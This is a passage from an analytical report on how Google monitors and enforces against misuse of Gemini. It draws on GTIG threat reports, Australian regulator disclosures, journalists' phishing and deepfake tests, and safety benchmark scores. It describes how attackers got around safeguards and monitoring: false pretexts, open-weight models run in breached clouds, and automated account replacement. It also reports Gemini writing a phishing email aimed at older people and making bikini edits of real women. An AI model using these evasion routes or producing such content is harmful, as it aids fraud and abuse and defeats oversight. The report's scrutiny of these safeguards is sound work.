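| May 2026: since the February report | PROMPTSPY malware; research into software flaws; relay network software | Unnamed model in the zero-day exploit | Disabled accounts, including those behind PROMPTSPY |
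| September 2026: April to June 2026 | Unfinished design for an automated break-in system | Unnamed coding chatbot in the theft of thousands of credentials | Disabled the assets behind the design |
| November 2026: the preceding quarter | None in Otto's account | Several unnamed models in exploit_agent | None in Otto's account |

### How far the evidence goes

The most serious attacks in the table all involved another company's model or an unnamed one. In the Gemini cases, groups mostly did research, wrote code and tested unfinished malware. Google's safeguards may be part of the reason, but capable attackers may also have avoided Gemini because they knew Google was watching. Riley reported that one suspected China-linked group ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its prompts away from commercial AI companies. The reports can't show which explanation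 matters more, because GTIG sees Gemini users' prompts but usually sees only traces of what attackers did with other models.

The reports are better evidence that Google acts on what it finds. Google names groups, describes their aims and, in some cases, links their prompts to later attacks. This is clearly more open than the 2023 response.

It is much harder to tell how well the enforcement works. In the PROMPTFLUX, APT42 and PROMPTSPY cases, Google wrote that it had disabled the "assets" involved, which could mean one free account or dozens of paid projects. It gave no number in these cases and did not say how long the accounts had been active before it noticed them. The closest it came to giving a detection speed was "real time", in the extraction case. It also did not estimate how many similar users it had missed, and the press accounts of the September and November reports contain no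 such figures either. The random audits that the British government suggested could produce at least a rough estimate.

Closing an account may not keep an attacker out, either. GTIG reported in May that attackers were using middlemen and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to paid models and to keep replacing their accounts. PROMPTSPY's operators can change its Gemini access keys remotely. A count of closed accounts would therefore be of little use without an estimate of how many of the same people came back.

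In May, Google listed classifiers and protections within the model alongside account closures. These safeguards could do more lasting good than closing accounts because they apply to every account. After several cases, Google said Gemini could now refuse the kind of help a group had sought, but it didn't give test results from before and after the change. It made this claim in February about a Chinese group that had used a false pretext, and in May it described another group using a similar one. Google didn't say how much help the second group got, so the updates may still have worked.

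Some of Google's best detections depended on the attackers' mistakes. TEMP.Zagros revealed its own server address, and Google said that poor security by the groups in the February report had enabled part of its wider action against them. More careful groups are less likely to appear in the reports.

Google also chooses which cases to publish, and it sells security products. On the day of the November report, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a Gemini-based product. In the GTIG reports, Google also invites readers to request a demonstration of its threat intelligence service. Google benefits if readers fear AI-driven attacks and if they think Gemini is under control, and the pattern in the table suits both interests. That doesn't make the cases false. GTIG has included findings that embarrass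 Google and has repeatedly played down the threat, for example by describing malware as unfinished. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that attacks like exploit_agent could leave organisations less time to respond, but he was commenting on Google's findings and had not checked them independently.

Google has good security reasons for leaving some details out, beyond keeping its detection methods secret. Naming the tool in the zero-day case could have pointed other criminals to systems whose owners hadn't yet installed a fix. If Google published how many of one group's accounts it had closed, that group could work out whether any were still open. A yearly total of closed accounts for all groups would carry much less risk, as would the typical time between an account's first misuse and its closure.

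## Evidence from regulators, journalists and outside reviewers

### What Google told the Australian regulator

Google chose what to include in its 2023 response and GTIG's reports. It had less choice in Australia, where the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can require companies to answer questions about harmful material. eSafety gave the messaging service Telegram an infringement notice for A$957,780 after it missed the deadline for its answers by more than five months.

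On 18 March 2024 eSafety sent Google a notice about terrorist and violent extremist material on YouTube, Google Drive and Gemini, with some questions about child sexual abuse material. The notice covered 1 April 2023 to 29 February 2024, which includes the week of the Bletchley summit. Google's answers, summarised in eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), are therefore good evidence of the protections its chatbot had when Google DeepMind replied to the British government.

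Google's answers to eSafety are more specific than that reply, which mentioned only "safety features". Google told eSafety that classifiers checked users' prompts, and that it could then block a prompt or steer Gemini towards a safer answer. It said other classifiers blocked unsafe answers before the user saw them. It also said it ran an algorithm over samples of the answers users had received, and that people reviewed the ones it flagged.

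Google had stronger tools against child abuse material than against terrorist material. It checked uploaded images by hash-matching, which reduces an image to a digital signature and compares it with the signatures of known abuse images. It didn't do this on Gemini for known terrorist images, although it already did on YouTube and Drive. eSafety criticised the difference and added that Google used classifiers to scan text prompts for child abuse but not for terrorism.

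The gap was probably narrower than that suggests. Google said its prompt classifiers also covered requests that might lead to violent content, and it had a separate classifier meant to recognise terrorist material in uploaded images. Hash-matching finds only copies of known images, so it can't catch new propaganda that Gemini generates. But it could have stopped someone from uploading a known propaganda picture and asking for a new version, and Google already had the signatures.

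During those eleven months, Google received 86 user reports of suspected child abuse material made with Gemini. It also received 258 reports that eSafety first described as being about terrorist and violent extremist material. Google later pointed out that it had reviewed these under its whole dangerous content policy, which is broader, and eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) corrected the description in July. News stories from March, such as the one in China Daily (2025), still use the original description.

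The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said the reports showed how critical it was for AI companies to build in safeguards and test whether they work. Google replied, in a Reuters story archived in the AI Incident Database, that the figures were worldwide user reports, not confirmed violations. That is true, but Google could not tell eSafety how many of the reports it had confirmed.

Nobody can work out a rate of misuse from these complaints. Usually only the person who asked for an answer can see it, and people who wanted abusive material are unlikely to report it. Other users may report an answer that merely offended them, so the number of violations could be far higher or far lower than the number of reports.

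Google has a better method for YouTube. Reviewers check the videos from a sample of views, and Google uses the results to estimate what share of all views went to videos that broke the rules. Google already samples Gemini's answers, so it could probably produce a similar estimate, but it told eSafety only that it uses those samples to improve the model.

Google's description of what happens after a report is also mostly about the model. Its staff review the answer and, if it broke a policy, try to stop Gemini from giving similar ones. They send confirmed child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Google didn't mention any penalty for the user in that description. Elsewhere, it said it may voluntarily give user information to the authorities if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical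 harm. The 2023 response had left out this rule.

### Phishing tests

Google's rules ban phishing outright, so a chatbot that writes a phishing email on request has clearly failed. Ramsey, at the British consumer group Which?, got both ChatGPT and Bard to write scam messages (*Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?*).

In a larger Reuters investigation, *Bots Help Us Create Perfect Phishing Scam*, Stecklow and McPherson (2025) worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, to test emails on older people. According to the full article, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), the reporters used chatbots to write several dozen emails and sent the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone to 108 volunteers. About 11% clicked. This figure can't be applied to Google's model because none of the nine emails came from Gemini. Heiding had limited the trial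 to five chatbots to suit the small number of volunteers.

In a separate test, a Reuters reporter asked Gemini for a phishing email aimed at senior citizens, without disguising the request. Gemini wrote one "for educational purposes only" and advised on the best time to send it. Kathy Stokes, who runs a fraud prevention service at AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, called this "beyond disturbing".

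Gemini did better in other attempts. When reporters asked for fake messages from the US tax authority and from large banks, four of the six chatbots eventually produced them, but Gemini did not. It also kept refusing a request that ChatGPT and Meta AI refused at first and then granted in new sessions. But when two journalists asked Gemini for a phishing email on the same day and gave similar reasons, it refused one and helped the other.

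Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently from one session to the next, so a single phishing email proves that Gemini's safeguards can fail, but a tester would have to repeat the same requests many times to learn how often they do. Reuters also tested only what Gemini would write, not whether Google would notice an account that kept asking.

Google told Reuters that the phishing answers broke its policies and that it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but it declined to describe the changes. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that one reason such failures persist is that companies weigh the harm of enforcing too little against the risk of annoying customers by refusing too much.

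### Sexualised images of real women

In December 2025 WIRED reported that Reddit users were using chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. In limited tests, WIRED found that basic prompts were enough to do this with Gemini and ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025). One Reddit user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a bikini version, which another user supplied. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it, and the forum where they appeared was banned.

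According to Legal Service India's paraphrase, Google replied that it bans sexually explicit content and is always improving its systems. This only partly answers the complaint, because a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't necessarily explicit, and a nudity filter may let it through. Google's ban on non-consensual intimate imagery is the better rule to apply, but Google would have to decide whether a bikini picture counts as intimate.

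Consent is also a problem, because Gemini can't detect it from a photograph. A woman may upload her own picture to see how a swimsuit would look, and a stranger may upload the same picture to humiliate her. Google could refuse all edits that undress a real person. This would inconvenience some honest users, but it would be much easier to enforce than a rule that depends on who is asking.

American senators cited the Reddit case the following month in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026). They also described how requests to the chatbot Grok for bikini pictures filled its social network, X, in late December. Outsiders could count those requests because they were public, but requests to Gemini are usually private, so journalists depend on their own tests and on users who share the results.

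### Benchmark scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Benchmarks avoid some of the problems with journalists' tests because testers give every model the same large set of prompts. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects scores from several benchmarks. The table shows the scores most relevant to misuse for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, so the Gemini scores are for an older model.

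| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| AIR-Bench | Refusal of requests that break laws or company policies (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| TrustLLM, safety part | Safety, including resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
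| Agent Red Teaming | Weakness against malicious use and planted instructions (lower is better) | 68.0 | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal part | Response to hazardous virology questions (lower is better) | 99.5 | 42.3 | 84.0 |

Gemini did worse than both rivals on four of the five benchmarks and better than both on TrustLLM. Two of the five measure resistance to jailbreaks and rank the three models in opposite orders, so relying on either alone would be unwise.

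The virology score is the most worrying. Experts chose questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone do serious harm. The Institute defines the score as a refusal rate, which would make Gemini's 99.5 almost perfect. But it treats lower scores as better when it averages the results, which would mean Gemini answered nearly every question. The second reading is more plausible, since the models from DeepSeek and Mistral, two companies with failing grades in the Index, both scored 100.

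Gemini's AIR-Bench score of 0.77 is also questionable. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts in four broad categories, and the Institute lists Gemini's score in each as between 0.81 and 0.85. Those scores can't average 0.77, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

Benchmarks like these measure how a model responds to a prompt but don't measure abuse monitoring. A real customer who sent Google thousands of such prompts might lose access long before sending them all. Google's outside testing has a similar gap. Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis examined Gemini 3.1 Pro before its release for dangers that included cyberattacks and weapons, and Google switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. Testing without filters is the right way to find out what the model can do, but it can't show whether the filters work. Google also paid for testing, which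 the Institute considers a limit on the testers' independence.

### The AI Safety Index grades

The Institute gave Google DeepMind a C overall, with a score of 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The company ranked third of nine, behind Anthropic with 2.66 and OpenAI with 2.28. It also received a C in the previous edition, in December 2025.

For the 2026 grades, the Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and gave it to seven experts in AI research and governance. The experts graded each company in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

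Google DeepMind also got a C for "current harms", the area closest to misuse. But its nine indicators include user privacy and military contracts, and the incidents listed for Google are lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' deaths, not cases of people using Gemini to hurt others. None of the nine covers how many accounts a company bans or how quickly it finds abuse, so a company could greatly improve its enforcement without changing its grade.

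The reviewers did credit Google with strong watermarking. Google's SynthID system hides a signal in the text and images that Gemini produces so that a detector can recognise them later. This could help a woman prove that a bikini picture of her is fake, but only after someone has made it. When the Institute collected its evidence, Google's online detector was open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, who had to join a waiting list.

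Google's Frontier Safety Framework also received a C. The reviewers found no clear statement of who has the authority to decide on safety concerns, and no internal or external audit. They also thought Google had in effect voided earlier commitments to pause development.

The Institute's notes on bug bounties are more useful for judging misuse than most of its grades. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 in spring 2026 for one that defeated its biological safeguards. Google still excludes jailbreaks from its own programme, but its rivals show that a company can pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks without paying for every bad answer.

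The Index's main weakness is that it depends on public documents and expert judgement. Google DeepMind also filled in the Institute's survey, but the Institute could not verify individual company claims and assumed that official reports were true. It acknowledged that it struggles to distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that discloses little, which was also a problem for the Cambridge review of the 2023 policies. The experts can also miss or undervalue what a company publishes. In its summary, the Institute praises OpenAI for its regular reports on disrupting malicious use, but it doesn't mention GTIG's in the entry for Google DeepMind.
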